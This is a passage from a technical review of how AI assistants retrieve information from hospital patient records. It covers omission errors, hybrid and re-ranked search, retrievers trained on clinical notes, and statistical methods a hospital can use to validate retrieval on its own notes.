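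Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 statements that the model had added without support (82%), but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that it had expanded wrongly (27%). The numbers are small, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

A doctor who has just seen the child may notice an unsupported statement because they know it isn't true. A wrongly expanded abbreviation may be harder to notice because it replaces something that was in the notes with a plausible phrase. If a model expanded "PCN" (here, penicillin) to "percutaneous nephrostomy" in a list of past problems, a busy reader could easily accept it and miss the warning about the drug.

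A pilot covering 100 admissions at NYU Langone Health also suggests that fluent text gets less scrutiny. Junior doctors edited a smaller share of AI-written hospital summaries than of physician-written ones, but senior doctors then found more errors in the AI versions, according to *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* in Becker's Hospital Review.

### Are omissions more dangerous than fabrications?

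Kim and colleagues argue that omissions can be particularly hard to recognise, because an answer can read well without an essential fact. If a summary states that the man tolerated amoxicillin in 2023, a doctor can check the cited note. If it leaves out his allergy, there is no statement or citation to check. The doctor would have to search the record again, which could mean reading hundreds of notes, and the assistant was supposed to save that work.

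But being harder to notice doesn't by itself make omissions more dangerous overall, because the total harm also depends on how often an error happens and how bad the consequences are. The children's hospital trial can't settle the comparison because it measured how often doctors caught two kinds of false text, but not how often they noticed omissions. It does show that doctors can miss false statements too, even when the text is in front of them.

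Leaving out a fact is also more dangerous when doctors don't expect the answer to include it, because they are less likely to notice that it's missing. Doctors expect an answer about antibiotics to mention allergies, so many would ask the patient if it didn't. They have no similar reason to expect a note that an antibiotic raised the patient's INR three years ago.

In the allergy example, the worst answer is "No known drug allergies", because it omits the allergy and fabricates a statement that there is none. If the model leaves out allergies altogether, the doctor may still ask about them, but the false statement removes the reason to ask. For questions with an expected answer, avoiding false reassurance is probably even more important than avoiding omissions.

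### Evidence of harm to patients

None of these studies traces a retrieval miss to an injured patient. In most, reviewers rated how harmful an error could be, not whether it harmed anyone.

Those ratings are often reassuring. Kornblith reports an average potential harm of 0.57 on a scale up to 7, with only three errors rated as potentially causing permanent harm or worse. In the children's hospital trial, reviewers found no discrepancies with serious consequences in any of the 117 final records. But with no such errors in 58 AI-drafted records, the true rate could be as high as about 5%. Stanford tested an AI tool for writing discharge summaries in one patient care unit. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries* reports some omissions and inaccuracies, but the risk was generally rated low.

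Doctors also make mistakes, so a fair test of AI should compare its work with theirs. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study of 1,294 discharge summaries from five London sites, about half written by clinicians and half by GPT-4o mini. Reviewers gave 26.2% of the AI summaries a score of 3 or higher for potential harm from missing or incorrect information, compared with 45.1% of the clinicians' summaries. However, the median stay was only three days, so there was little for a search to miss.

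The comparison was closer in a Dutch hospital, where *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* found that, across 292 pairs, the doctors' summaries were slightly more complete and there was no significant difference in correctness. The most relevant test for record search is a randomised trial of Duke's assistant, Scout, with 20 participants and 200 structured cases. Gao and others at Duke found that accuracy and completeness with Scout were no worse than with ordinary chart review, within a margin set for the trial, and that the work took 37.6% less time. Evidently, a system can miss some passages and still perform as well as a person working in a hurry.

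Kim and colleagues found less encouraging results when dermatologists reviewed the diagnoses that a small model suggested for 40 real patients. The model missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in six cases in each of three conditions: no retrieval, ordinary retrieval and improved retrieval. Improved retrieval raised the share of suitable suggestions, but there was no sign that it prevented the most serious misses.

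Trials of this size would be unlikely to detect rare but severe harm. Suppose one patient in 100 has a dangerous allergy that appears only in old notes, the search misses 20% of these, and one time in ten neither the doctor, the patient nor the pharmacist catches the problem. The chance of harm is then

$$0.01\times0.20\times0.10=0.0002$$

or one in 5,000 questions about antibiotics. A trial with 200 such questions would expect 0.04 cases. These numbers are invented, but they show how a system could pass every trial so far and still occasionally injure someone once thousands of doctors use it.

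Routine use may not reveal those injuries either. Griot and colleagues found that users of the Brussels hospital's assistant, which searches both records and literature, gave less feedback after the pilot, even as the system spread to 1,028 people. A doctor who never learns of the 2014 note also has no reason to report that the search missed it.

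## Ways to improve retrieval from patient records

Developers can change the query, reorder the results or train a new retriever on patient notes. Changing the query is the cheapest option and the easiest to try in a system a hospital already uses.

### Adding synonyms to the query

Query expansion adds other names for the search terms to the query, so that word matching can find notes that use them. In the record of the woman on warfarin, the discharge summary said "Coumadin held" and scored zero under BM25. If the software adds "Coumadin" to the query and no other chunk contains the word, its IDF is $\ln(199.5/1.5)=4.89$, which lifts the summary to third place. The note about Bactrim still scores zero, because Bactrim is an antibiotic and not another name for warfarin.

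Zhao and colleagues tested this on CliniQ by adding synonyms and narrower terms from UMLS, a large medical vocabulary. Within one patient's summary, BM25's MRR rose from 44.8 to 53.1 for passages that used a synonym, and from 42.8 to 51.2 for passages that named a subtype. For abbreviations it barely changed, from 38.6 to 38.4. UMLS contains many abbreviations, but probably not all the shorthand in hospital notes, and short abbreviations are often ambiguous.

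The score for implied findings rose only from 36.3 to 38.1. UMLS also records which drugs may treat which diseases, so the team tried adding these related terms, but the results got worse. That isn't surprising, since hypertension, for example, has dozens of treatments, and many of them have other uses.

When the search covered all patients, expansion raised recall@100 slightly but lowered MRR, most of all for drug queries. Most drug names appear in the notes word for word, so the plain query already worked well and the extra terms mainly made it easier for other chunks to outrank the right ones. Common words in a synonym can also worsen the ranking. Adding "high blood pressure" to a search for hypertension adds three words, and BM25 normally scores each word separately, so a note about a high fever and blood cultures scores higher than it should.

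### Reciprocal rank fusion

Word matching and embeddings miss different passages, which is the case for hybrid retrieval. But their scores are on different scales. In the warfarin example, the phone note scored 6.93 with BM25 and 0.98 with cosine similarity, and adding those numbers would make little sense. Reciprocal rank fusion (RRF) uses only the ranks:

$$\text{RRF}(d)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{c+r_i(d)}$$

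Here $r_i(d)$ is the rank of chunk $d$ in the $i$-th ranking, and $c$ is a constant, usually 60. Suppose the dense retriever ranks chunk A first and BM25 ranks it fortieth, while both rank chunk B fifth:

$$\text{A: }\frac{1}{61}+\frac{1}{100}=0.0264\qquad\qquad\text{B: }\frac{1}{65}+\frac{1}{65}=0.0308$$

B wins. If the constant were 0, A would win by 1.025 to 0.4. A larger constant shrinks the advantage of first place over fifth, and B scores higher than A once the constant exceeds about 4. With a constant of 60, A would have to rank ninth or better in BM25 to beat B.

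RRF therefore favours chunks that both methods rank fairly high, which is a problem when only one method ranks the right chunk high. The dense retriever ranked the warfarin patient's discharge summary second, but the summary contained neither query word, "warfarin" or "stopped". If a chunk with a BM25 score of zero gets no credit from the BM25 ranking, the summary's fused score is only $1/62=0.0161$. All 12 chunks that contain either word score higher, including the one about simvastatin, so the summary falls from second place to thirteenth.

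Adding "Coumadin" to the BM25 query fixes this. The summary then ranks second in one list and third in the other, and its fused score of 0.0320 puts it back in second place. However, the Bactrim note, which was sixth in the dense ranking, is now fourteenth.

Zhao and colleagues tested fusion with expanded queries, combining BM25 with two dense retrievers, NV-Embed-v2 and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. Across all patients, recall@100 rose from 51.5 with NV-Embed-v2 alone to 61.9 with fusion, and MRR rose from 59.5 to 67.0. These are large gains for a method that needs no training, although CliniQ's incomplete multi-patient labels probably favour word matching and may slightly overstate the benefit of fusion. Within one patient's summary, where the labels are more complete, MRR rose from 86.6 to 89.9.

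The single-patient results by type of match show where that gain came from:

| Match type | BM25 with synonyms | NV-Embed-v2 | Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| String | 83.9 | 87.7 | 94.3 |
| Synonym | 53.1 | 84.3 | 85.0 |
| Abbreviation | 38.4 | 71.5 | 69.2 |
| Subtype | 51.2 | 74.4 | 73.7 |
| Implication | 38.1 | 59.6 | 56.9 |

Nearly all of the gain from fusion came from exact string matches. Fusion did worse than NV-Embed-v2 alone on abbreviations and implications, because BM25 handles both poorly and its ranking still counts for a third of the total. For drug queries across all patients, fusion was also worse than BM25 alone at ranking a relevant chunk near the top, though it found many more of the relevant chunks overall. BM25 alone may be enough for a team that mostly looks up drug names.

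### Re-ranking the best candidates

A re-ranker processes the question and a chunk together and scores how relevant the chunk is. A dense retriever can't take the question into account when it embeds a chunk, because it computes the embeddings before anyone asks a question. In principle, a re-ranker can detect that "no evidence of" comes before the diagnosis, or that the patient's father had the disease, not the patient. It is too slow to run on every chunk, so systems use it only on candidates from a faster search.

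*Evaluating Biomedical Reranking for LLM-Based Question Answering over Longitudinal Clinical Notes* (Ali, Strachan and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test on patient notes. The test used the records of 200 patients who had had weight-loss surgery, averaging about 356 chunks each, and 1,000 questions, each with one designated source chunk. BM25 and an embedding model based on PubMedBERT each supplied up to 30 candidates. MedCPT's re-ranker then chose ten, and Qwen3-8B, a small language model, wrote the answer. Everything ran on the hospital's own computers.

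Hit@10 is the share of questions whose source chunk appears among the first ten results:

| Method | Hit@10 | MRR |
|---|---|---|
| PubMedBERT embeddings | 37.9% | 0.162 |
| BM25 | 43.7% | 0.224 |
| Weighted fusion | 46.6% | 0.237 |
| Both sets of candidates, re-ranked | 60.6% | 0.325 |

Re-ranking brought the source chunk into the top ten for 171 questions and pushed it out for 31.

Some of this gain may reflect a weakness in the fusion method. Because BM25 did better on these records, Ali and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.7 and the embeddings 0.3:

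$$s(d)=\frac{0.3}{60+r_{\text{dense}}(d)}+\frac{0.7}{60+r_{\text{BM25}}(d)}$$

A chunk that is missing from one list scores zero for that list. A chunk found only by the embeddings can therefore score at most $0.3/61=0.0049$, while the thirtieth chunk in the BM25 list scores at least $0.7/90=0.0078$. When the BM25 list had 30 chunks, a chunk found only by the embeddings could never reach the top ten. The re-ranker did not use these scores and could promote such chunks, so its lead might be smaller over a fusion that weighted the two lists more evenly.

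The answers improved less than the search did. A language model judged 48.6% of them correct after re-ranking, up from 44.8% before (95% confidence interval for the gain: 1.1 to 6.5 points). With re-ranking, 63.4% of answers were correct when the source chunk was in the top ten, and 25.9% when it wasn't. If those rates had held for the extra hits, a 14-point rise in Hit@10 would have added about $0.14\times37.5=5.3$ points. The actual gain of 3.8 points is close to that estimate, which suggests that most of the shortfall came from how the small language model used the evidence it received.

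A re-ranker also can't recover a chunk that the first search missed. The source chunk was missing from the candidates for 222 questions, and for another 172 it was a candidate but the re-ranker left it outside the top ten. Some of these misses may be harmless, since the test counted only the source chunk and another note could contain the same fact.

The study has other weaknesses. The team chose its settings using the same patients it used for the results, and it used Qwen3-8B to score answers that the same model had generated. No human checked the questions or the scores.

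The starting retriever was also not strong, and re-ranking can help a strong retriever less. On the case reports in OGCaReBench, Lee and colleagues found that MedCPT's re-ranker raised the recall@10 of PubMedBERT embeddings by 14.5%, but it barely changed the recall of BGE-large, the best retriever, and lowered its nDCG@10 by 3.2%. A hospital that already has a good retriever should therefore check that a re-ranker helps before adding one.

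Developers can learn what to fix by counting losses at each step, as the weight-loss study did. *A Deterministic Multi-Stage Retrieval Pipeline for Longitudinal EHR Question Answering* (2026), from King's College London, divides the search into four stages and measures each one separately, so a developer can see at which stage a passage dropped out. The system is also deterministic, meaning that the same search always gives the same results.

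The new system's 22–23% advantage in recall over dense retrieval is relative. If the dense retriever found half of the relevant passages, the new system would find about 61%. The answers also improved. The expert-labelled half of the test used real intensive-care records and concerned heart disease, so the gain might differ in a cancer clinic, for example.

### Searching for clinical entities

UMLS can suggest only the names in its own lists, while doctors invent their own. Lopez, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical entity augmented retrieval for clinical information extraction*, collect the names from the notes themselves. Their system, CLEAR, works on clinical entities, which are terms for things such as diseases, drugs and symptoms. To find out whether a patient has depression, it goes through these steps:

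1. A language model reads the notes and lists all the clinical entities in them.
2. An embedding model and GPT-4 pick out the entities related to depression.
3. UMLS and GPT-4 add synonyms that the first step may have missed.
4. The software finds every place where one of these terms occurs and takes the 150 words on either side.
5. A language model reads those extracts and decides whether the note shows that the patient has depression, rules it out or leaves it uncertain.

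The task in the main comparison was to extract 13 facts, including diagnoses, housing and employment, from the notes of Stanford patients in treatment for opioid addiction. Averaged over six language models, F1 was 0.90 with CLEAR, 0.86 with embedding retrieval and 0.79 with full notes. CLEAR used about 1,100 tokens per note, compared with 3,800 for embedding retrieval and 6,100 for full notes.

Taking names from the notes made a large difference. When Lopez and colleagues skipped this step and relied on UMLS and GPT-4 for synonyms, GPT-4's average F1 fell from 0.97 to 0.86. It fell by 0.40 for substance use disorder, but by 0.02 or less for homelessness and six other facts. A list of synonyms is evidently good enough for some topics but not for others, and it's hard to know which without testing.

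CLEAR's lead over embedding retrieval may come more from giving the language model fewer passages than from finding better text. The two methods retrieved much the same passages, and the overlap was as high when embedding retrieval led to a wrong answer as when it led to a right one. But the embedding model ranked the most useful passages lower in the cases it got wrong. The language model labelled each passage in a separate call, and software then combined the labels. Embedding retrieval supplied about five passages per note and CLEAR fewer than two, so the model had more chances to produce a wrong label with embedding retrieval.

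CLEAR suits research projects that need the same few facts from thousands of notes. Lopez and colleagues tested it by searching one note at a time, and the median note had only about 1,800 tokens. They did not test it on open questions such as "Why has she stopped warfarin?", where the useful entity to search for is Bactrim, which the question would not suggest.

CLEAR finds each mention and leaves the language model to work out what it means, but a system can also label the mentions beforehand. *ClinicalBench* (2026) tested retrieval from a knowledge graph (a database of facts and the links between them) that distinguished active from resolved conditions. On questions about hospital records from MIMIC-IV, this method scored 68.5%, compared with 59.2% when Claude Opus read all the notes in date order. On questions about a patient's current state, it scored 70.0% against 18.0%, but the two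 methods were much closer on questions about the past.

Old, copied text needs this kind of repair. However, the paper calls the winning version an "oracle", which suggests it received some information a working system would have to infer. An earlier version that also searched guidelines and medical calculators scored lower, probably because the extra material crowded out the patient's own records.

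### Rewriting the question with a language model

A language model can also write a better query. Rewriting works with whatever index a hospital has, whereas *ClinicalBench* and CLEAR both rely on preparing the notes in advance. *A Reproducibility Study of LLM-Based Query Reformulation* (2026) describes several approaches from general web search. GenQR has the model suggest extra search terms. QA-Expand has it break the question into three smaller ones and guess the answer to each, then searches with the best guesses. LameR retrieves ten documents with the original query, then has the model write five new versions of the query based on what they contain.

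Using a model's guessed answer to search patient records is risky. The model may well guess correctly why doctors in general stop warfarin, but it can't know why a particular patient stopped. If it guesses that the patient kept falling, the search will favour notes about falls. Kim and colleagues saw this problem with medical literature, where a wrong draft diagnosis led the search away from the right one.

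LameR's approach seems safer for records because it draws on the patient's notes. It works much like a search agent, but with a fixed number of steps.

As of 2026, there is little direct evidence on whether rewriting queries improves retrieval from patient notes. *EHR-RAG* (2026) covers the structured part of the record and was tested on predictions, such as whether a patient would have a long hospital stay. Its system refines the query over several rounds, and every score fell when the researchers removed that step. For medical literature, *PICOs-RAG* (2025) reports that using a large language model alone to rewrite queries brought back long results full of irrelevant text. To avoid this, its system organises the query under four headings that doctors use to frame research questions: patient, intervention, comparison and outcome. Those headings suit questions about clinical trials better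 than questions about why a patient's prescription changed.

### Training a retriever on hospital notes

If retrievers fail on patient notes because they were trained on other kinds of text, training them on notes should help. DR.EHR is the most thorough attempt so far. Zhao and colleagues cut 332,000 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV into 5.8 million chunks, then trained models in two stages to match each chunk with medical terms.

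The first stage teaches medical vocabulary. Software finds the terms in each chunk that also appear in BIOS, a large biomedical knowledge graph. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, spells out the abbreviations. The software then uses BIOS to add synonyms, broader terms and related terms, such as a disease that a drug may treat. It leaves out narrower terms, because a note about kidney failure doesn't establish which type the patient has. This produces about 138 matching terms per chunk, or 802 million chunk-term pairs in total.

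In the second stage, Llama reads each chunk and lists the diseases, procedures and drugs that the text mentions or implies. This adds 86 million pairs. A medical student checked a sample of 831 of these terms and accepted 85%.

The usual contrastive loss assumes one right answer per query, but here a chunk has dozens. Zhao and colleagues used a loss function that handles many matching terms at once:

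$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\in P}e^{-\alpha(S_j-\lambda)}\Big)+\frac{1}{\beta}\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\in N}e^{\beta(S_j-\lambda)}\Big)$$

$S_j$ is the cosine similarity between the chunk and term $j$. $P$ is the set of matching terms and $N$ the set of non-matching ones, both excluding terms that the model already separates by a clear margin. With the paper's settings of $\alpha=2$, $\beta=50$ and $\lambda=0.5$, a single non-matching term at a similarity of 0.6 adds $\log(1+e^{5})/50=0.10$ to the loss, while one at 0.4 adds almost nothing. Training therefore pushes non-matching terms below about 0.5 and then has little further effect on them. A matching term at 0.6 still adds 0.30, so training keeps pulling it closer to the chunk.

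The smaller DR.EHR model has 110 million parameters and starts from bge-base. The larger has 7 billion and starts from NV-Embed-v2. These are their multi-patient MRRs on CliniQ, next to those of the models they started from:

| Query type | bge-base | DR.EHR-small | NV-Embed-v2 | DR.EHR-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 44.2 | 52.6 | 55.2 | 55.1 |
| Procedure | 38.2 | 43.9 | 48.7 | 44.3 |
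| Drug | 72.5 | 91.0 | 69.2 | 93.6 |
| All | 55.0 | 67.1 | 59.5 | 69.0 |

The small model's Recall@100 rose from 39.5 to 64.1. For searches within one patient's summary, its MRR rose from 82.5 to 93.0, and abbreviations improved most, from 55.2 to 82.6. Overall, it beat every general-domain retriever, including models more than 60 times its size.

Drug queries accounted for about two-thirds of the small model's multi-patient gain in MRR and all of the large model's. Training left the large model's MRR unchanged on disease queries and lowered it by more than four points on procedure queries, although its recall@100 rose by about nine points for diseases and three for procedures.

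The fusion of existing retrievers had an MRR of 67.0 and a recall@100 of 61.9, surprisingly close to DR.EHR-small's scores. But it required a 7-billion-parameter model, OpenAI's embedding service and a word index, while DR.EHR-small works alone and can run on modest hardware.

### How far DR.EHR supports the training-data explanation

DR.EHR-small has the same design and starting point as bge-base, so its extra training must have caused the improvement. It's less clear which part of that training was responsible.

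The new pairs contained hospital notes, but they also resembled the test very closely, unlike a general-domain retriever's training data. CliniQ's queries are short names of diseases, procedures and drugs, and the second stage trained the model on exactly those three types. Both projects also cut the notes into 100-word chunks and used similar definitions of a match, which included terms that a passage implies.

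The training and test notes came from the same Boston hospital. MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV both include patients from 2008 to 2012, so some patients, and perhaps some summaries, may appear in both. In describing how it prepared the training data, the team does not mention removing this overlap. The model never trained on CliniQ's labels, but it may have learned the hospital's templates and shorthand, or trained on some of the test passages.

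The team's ablation tests, which remove one part of the training at a time, help separate these effects. Without the first stage, multi-patient MRR fell only from 67.1 to 65.6 and recall@100 from 64.1 to 60.4, so most of the gain came from the terms that Llama generated. Within the first stage, each kind of term improved the type of match one would expect. On a combined score for single-patient search, adding spelled-out abbreviations raised abbreviation matches from 78.3 to 80.4, broader terms raised subtype matches from 71.3 to 75.7, and related terms raised implication matches from 64.2 to 67.6.

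One test changed only the query types in the second stage. After training on drug names alone, the small model's combined multi-patient score was 85.5 for drugs but 33.3 for diseases, below the 40.5 that bge-base scored with no clinical training. The notes still came from the same hospital, so exposure to clinical text is not enough, and training on the wrong pairs can make a retriever worse at other searches.

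This supports a narrower version of the training-data explanation, that a retriever does well on the kinds of pairs it was trained on. It is weaker evidence that training on medical literature limits MedCPT's performance. To test that, researchers could train one copy of bge-base on pairs from journal articles and another on the same number of pairs, in the same format, from patient notes. They could then compare the two on records from a hospital that supplied none of the training data.

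Zhao and colleagues also tried the models on 19,121 full questions from older datasets. Each search covered one patient's note, and the score is MRR:

| Dataset | bge-base | DR.EHR-small | NV-Embed-v2 | DR.EHR-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhyQA | 79.9 | 85.4 | 84.8 | 87.6 |
| emrQA, risk factors | 32.4 | 43.8 | 46.6 | 44.6 |
| emrQA, relations | 70.0 | 77.5 | 72.4 | 78.2 |
| emrQA, medication | 73.4 | 82.2 | 81.1 | 83.1 |
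| RxWhyQA | 66.1 | 84.7 | 77.3 | 85.2 |

The small model improved on all five datasets, even though it had trained only on single terms. The large model got slightly worse on one. The datasets come from public research challenges, and some of their notes were written at other hospitals, so familiar templates probably don't explain all of the gains. But most of the questions contain a term that also appears word for word in the note, as the team points out. This favours DR.EHR, which is especially good at matching exact strings.

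The results were more mixed on questions that named several things. On medication questions of this type, the small model scored 75.9 and bge-base 75.8, while the large model scored 76.7 and NV-Embed-v2 79.0.

### The Essen study

*Improving Retrieval Augmented Generation for Health Care by Fine-Tuning Clinical Embedding Models* (Arzideh, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) describes a retriever trained on full questions instead of single terms. The team took 400,000 German documents from University Hospital Essen, split equally between radiology reports, discharge letters, pathology reports and operation notes. A language model wrote five questions for each short chunk of text. Filtering left 11 million pairs of questions and chunks, and the team used 8.8 million of them to train multilingual-e5-large, a general-domain model. Training took about eight days on one high-end graphics processor.

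A physician checked 200 of the pairs and found problems in 24%. In most of these, the chunk didn't contain the answer to the question. Training on the pairs still raised mean average precision over the first 100 results from 0.14 to 0.27 in a search across 26,358 patients from the same hospital, none of whom were in the training data. Another version reached 0.25 after training on text in which names and other identifying details had been replaced, so a hospital could share such a model with little loss of accuracy.

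Both scores look low partly because of how the team decided which chunks were relevant. They used questions that the language model had written for more than one chunk, and counted only those chunks as correct. Such questions tend to be generic, like "What is the diagnosis?", which thousands of other chunks could reasonably answer. The same language model also wrote the training questions, which gave the trained retriever an advantage in recognising that model's style.

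When the search covered only one patient, the benefit almost disappeared. BERTScore, which measures how similar an answer's wording is to a reference answer, rose from 0.778 to 0.781, and the team did not test whether the difference was statistically significant. BERTScore can also miss a swapped "left" and "right" or a lost "no". A separate score for ranking relevant chunks above irrelevant ones improved more clearly, from 0.87 to 0.92. Each patient typically had fewer than 30 chunks and the system retrieved three, so the original model already found most of what it needed. The gain might be larger for a patient with hundreds of notes, which would be harder to search.

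Arzideh and colleagues didn't compare their model with BM25, a hybrid system or a re-ranker, so one of those might have done as well without eight days of training. They also didn't test it on documents from any other hospital. Their English results come from machine translations of the same German notes, which look quite different from what an English-speaking doctor would write. They warn that the model may have learned Essen's templates along with its medical language, and have released the version trained on pseudonymised text so that other hospitals can check this.

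## Testing retrieval in a hospital before and during use

A hospital can't tell from published scores whether a retriever will work on its own notes, because rankings change between collections. Mikkelsen concludes that local validation should be mandatory. A useful local test has to find the passages the search missed, which takes more work than checking the ones it returned.

### Choosing the questions

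The best source of test questions is a log of what clinicians have already asked. In *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) used software to sort the queries in the logs of Stanford's ChatEHR into 849 clusters of medical tasks. Summaries made up 30.3% of queries. Another 27.6% were record review, such as checking whether a patient had had any recent chemotherapy. Two clinicians agreed with the software's sorting on average for only 73.5% of 100 sampled queries, so someone should also read the questions that go into a test.

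A simple random sample of logged questions overrepresents the heaviest users. At Duke, Yeh and colleagues found that the fifth of users with the most tasks per active day submitted 59% of all tasks. Attending physicians asked for summaries about half the time, while registered nurses most often wanted the assistant to evaluate or calculate something. A hospital could sample questions separately from each role and limit how many come from any one person.

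A hospital that has no log yet can ask clinicians to write their questions before they open the chart. People who write a question while looking at the answer tend to reuse the answer's words, which favours BM25, as happened in Mikkelsen's benchmark.

The sample also needs hard questions, because a test made only of simple look-ups can miss problems that appear in complex tasks. *EHR-MCP* (2025) tested a language model that used search tools inside a real record system to help manage infectious diseases. The model was nearly perfect on simple retrieval tasks, but on complex ones it had trouble choosing the right search settings and interpreting the results.

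### Finding every supporting passage

Clinicians then mark the passages that support each answer. Judging only what the system retrieved is quickest, but this measures how much of the retrieved text is useful and can't identify what the system missed.

Suppose a record has 2,000 chunks and the system retrieves 50, of which 10 are relevant. A reviewer who reads only those 50 cannot see what the system missed. Another reviewer reads a random 300 of the remaining 1,950 and finds three relevant chunks, or 1%. This suggests that the system missed about 20 relevant chunks and found 10 of roughly 30, a recall of 33%. This estimate is rough because the 95% interval around the 1% runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%, so recall could be from 15% to 71%.

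Random sampling doesn't help much when the answer depends on a single chunk. If the system missed that chunk, a sample of 300 would have only a 15% chance of including it. The surest method is to read the whole record, which is practical for a patient with 20 notes but not for one with thousands.

For long records, a hospital can run several different searches and have clinicians judge all the results. Cahoon and colleagues similarly combined BM25, dense retrieval and exact matching to find later copies of each fact in BRIE, the Stanford benchmark, then used a language model to confirm the candidates. Clinicians could add searches for brand names, local abbreviations and drugs that imply a diagnosis.

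The overlap between two searches gives some idea of what both have missed. Suppose search A finds 40 relevant passages and search B finds 30, with 20 in common. B found half of A's passages, so if the two searches miss things independently, B probably found about half of all the relevant passages:

$$N\approx\frac{40\times30}{20}=60$$

Together the two searches found 50 passages, and they probably both missed about ten more. The real number is likely to be higher, because searches tend to miss the same difficult passages, such as ones that only imply a diagnosis.

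Some of this marking needs specialist knowledge. Duke's clinicians tested a task for discharge summaries and found that the model occasionally misread dose descriptions and added up the doses wrongly. According to Yeh and colleagues, the output looked plausible enough that only reviewers familiar with clinical documentation could spot the error. Two clinicians should also mark at least some of the same questions, since BRIE's reviewers disagreed about whether 116 answers were complete.

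### Finding where each fact was lost

For each fact in the reference answer, the hospital should record whether it was in the search index, in the passages given to the language model, and in the final answer:

| In the index? | Retrieved? | In the answer? | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | The data feed or a filter left the document out |
| Yes | No | No | The retriever missed it |
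| Yes | Yes | No | The language model left it out |
| Yes | No | Yes | The model guessed, or used a source outside the notes |

Missing documents are easy to mistake for poor retrieval. In Brussels, one reported omission involved pathology results that the hospital's software had not indexed correctly. The assistant described by Griot and colleagues also reads no more than 20 of the hospital's own documents, up to 50,000 characters in total, and the ten most recent documents of certain types from other providers. A better embedding model could not recover a note that those limits exclude.

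Stanford guards against missing data in its automated tasks by periodically re-extracting the records of some test patients. Staff compare the new data with the old, which can show that a type of document has stopped arriving.

The test should use the complete system as the hospital will install it. Vithanage and colleagues built the same RAG design with two common software toolkits, LangChain and LlamaIndex, which split text and assembled prompts differently. Accuracy was 47% lower with LlamaIndex when the prompt contained three worked examples, and 12% lower when it contained five. Such details can matter more than the embedding model, where the differences were not statistically significant. The study measured the information extracted, not the passages found, and it doesn't show that one toolkit is generally better.

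The hospital should run BM25 on the same questions as a baseline, because it needs little computing power and sometimes performs better. It should also break the results down by note type, specialty, age of the evidence and number of facts needed, because an overall average can hide large differences. In BRIE, for example, language models given the newest notes had an average fact recall of 0.76 on questions about imaging but 0.67 on questions about disease progression.

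### How many questions are enough

Suppose the search finds all the necessary evidence for 180 of 200 independent questions, a success rate of 90%. The 95% interval is approximately

$$0.90\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.90\times0.10}{200}}=0.90\pm0.042$$

or 86% to 94%. The true miss rate could therefore be as low as 6% or as high as 14%.

This formula fails when there are no misses, because it gives an interval with no width. A better approach is to find the highest miss rate $p$ that would still have a 5% chance of producing no misses in $n$ questions:

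$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

| Questions tested, with no misses | The true miss rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Duke's users submitted about 80,000 tasks in 11 months. If the system had missed important evidence in 1% of them, about 800 answers would have been affected. A perfect result on 300 test questions would not rule out a 1% miss rate.

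Duke's own rules for reusable prompts start with much smaller samples. Before staff share a prompt with a few colleagues, it must have a success rate above 85% for accuracy, completeness and relevance on at least five patients. Before they share it with six to 20 users, they must evaluate at least 30 runs. These checks can catch a prompt that fails often, but the table shows that the true failure rate could still be high even after five or 30 perfect results. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the thresholds.

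The calculations also assume that the questions are independent. Ten questions about one patient are usually less informative than ten about different patients, because a badly organised chart can affect all of them. If each patient contributes $m$ questions and the results within a patient have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of questions is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

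With 200 questions spread evenly across 20 patients and a correlation of 0.2 between results from the same patient, the effective sample size is $200/2.8 \approx 71$ questions. A 90% success rate would then have a 95% confidence interval of about 83% to 97%.

Results for subgroups are even less certain. If a specialty has 40 questions and the search succeeds on 36, the interval is roughly 77% to 96%. A random sample may also contain very few rare but difficult questions. In BRIE, only 63 of 508 questions needed evidence from more than 180,000 tokens back, so a random sample of 200 similar questions would contain about 25. A hospital should deliberately include more such questions, then weight each group by how often it occurs in practice when calculating the overall rate.

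Comparing two retrievers takes fewer questions if both are tested on the same ones. Suppose BM25 succeeds on 166 of 200 questions and a dense retriever on 180. Only the questions on which exactly one of them succeeds help to choose between them. Suppose there are 34 of these, and the dense retriever succeeds on 24 and BM25 on 10. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. This is evidence of a difference, even though their separate confidence intervals overlap.

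### Rerunning BRIE on newer records

Marking evidence by hand is slow, and a test set goes out of date as patients and templates change. Cahoon and colleagues designed BRIE so that physicians could check the question-writing software once, and researchers could then rerun it on newer records.

For each patient, Gemini 2.5 Pro drafts 15 questions from the facts it extracted earlier and selects 10. Its instructions are to write questions about single events in the last two years, questions about older events, and questions that link several facts. The 15 physicians who checked the first batch judged 83.7% of the questions clinically relevant and 89.8% of the answers complete, but thought only 73.3% of the questions sounded like something a clinician would ask.

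The team then ran the generator on 100 patients admitted in 2026, two years after the latest admissions in the original set. This produced 1,000 questions, which no clinician checked. They tested only one language model on the new set, Qwen 3.5 27B. Its average fact recall was 0.70, compared with 0.73 on the original benchmark, and it still did worse when the evidence was old or spread over several encounters.

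These results suggest that the 2026 questions are about as hard as the old ones. They don't show that the new questions are as good, because average recall was 0.73 both before and after the physicians' review removed 167 of the 675 old questions for quality reasons. Physicians would have to check a sample of the 2026 questions to judge their quality.

Cahoon and colleagues acknowledge that the generator has also not been shown to work at other hospitals. All the notes came from Stanford, the original patients were adults with at least 100 notes each, and the benchmark leaves out structured data. If unfamiliar shorthand caused Gemini to overlook a fact, no question would test that fact, and the hospital could not tell whether the retriever misses it too. A hospital that adopts the generator should repeat the physicians' review on its own records. It should also save the passages that each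 search retrieves, because BRIE scores only the final answers.

### Feedback in Brussels

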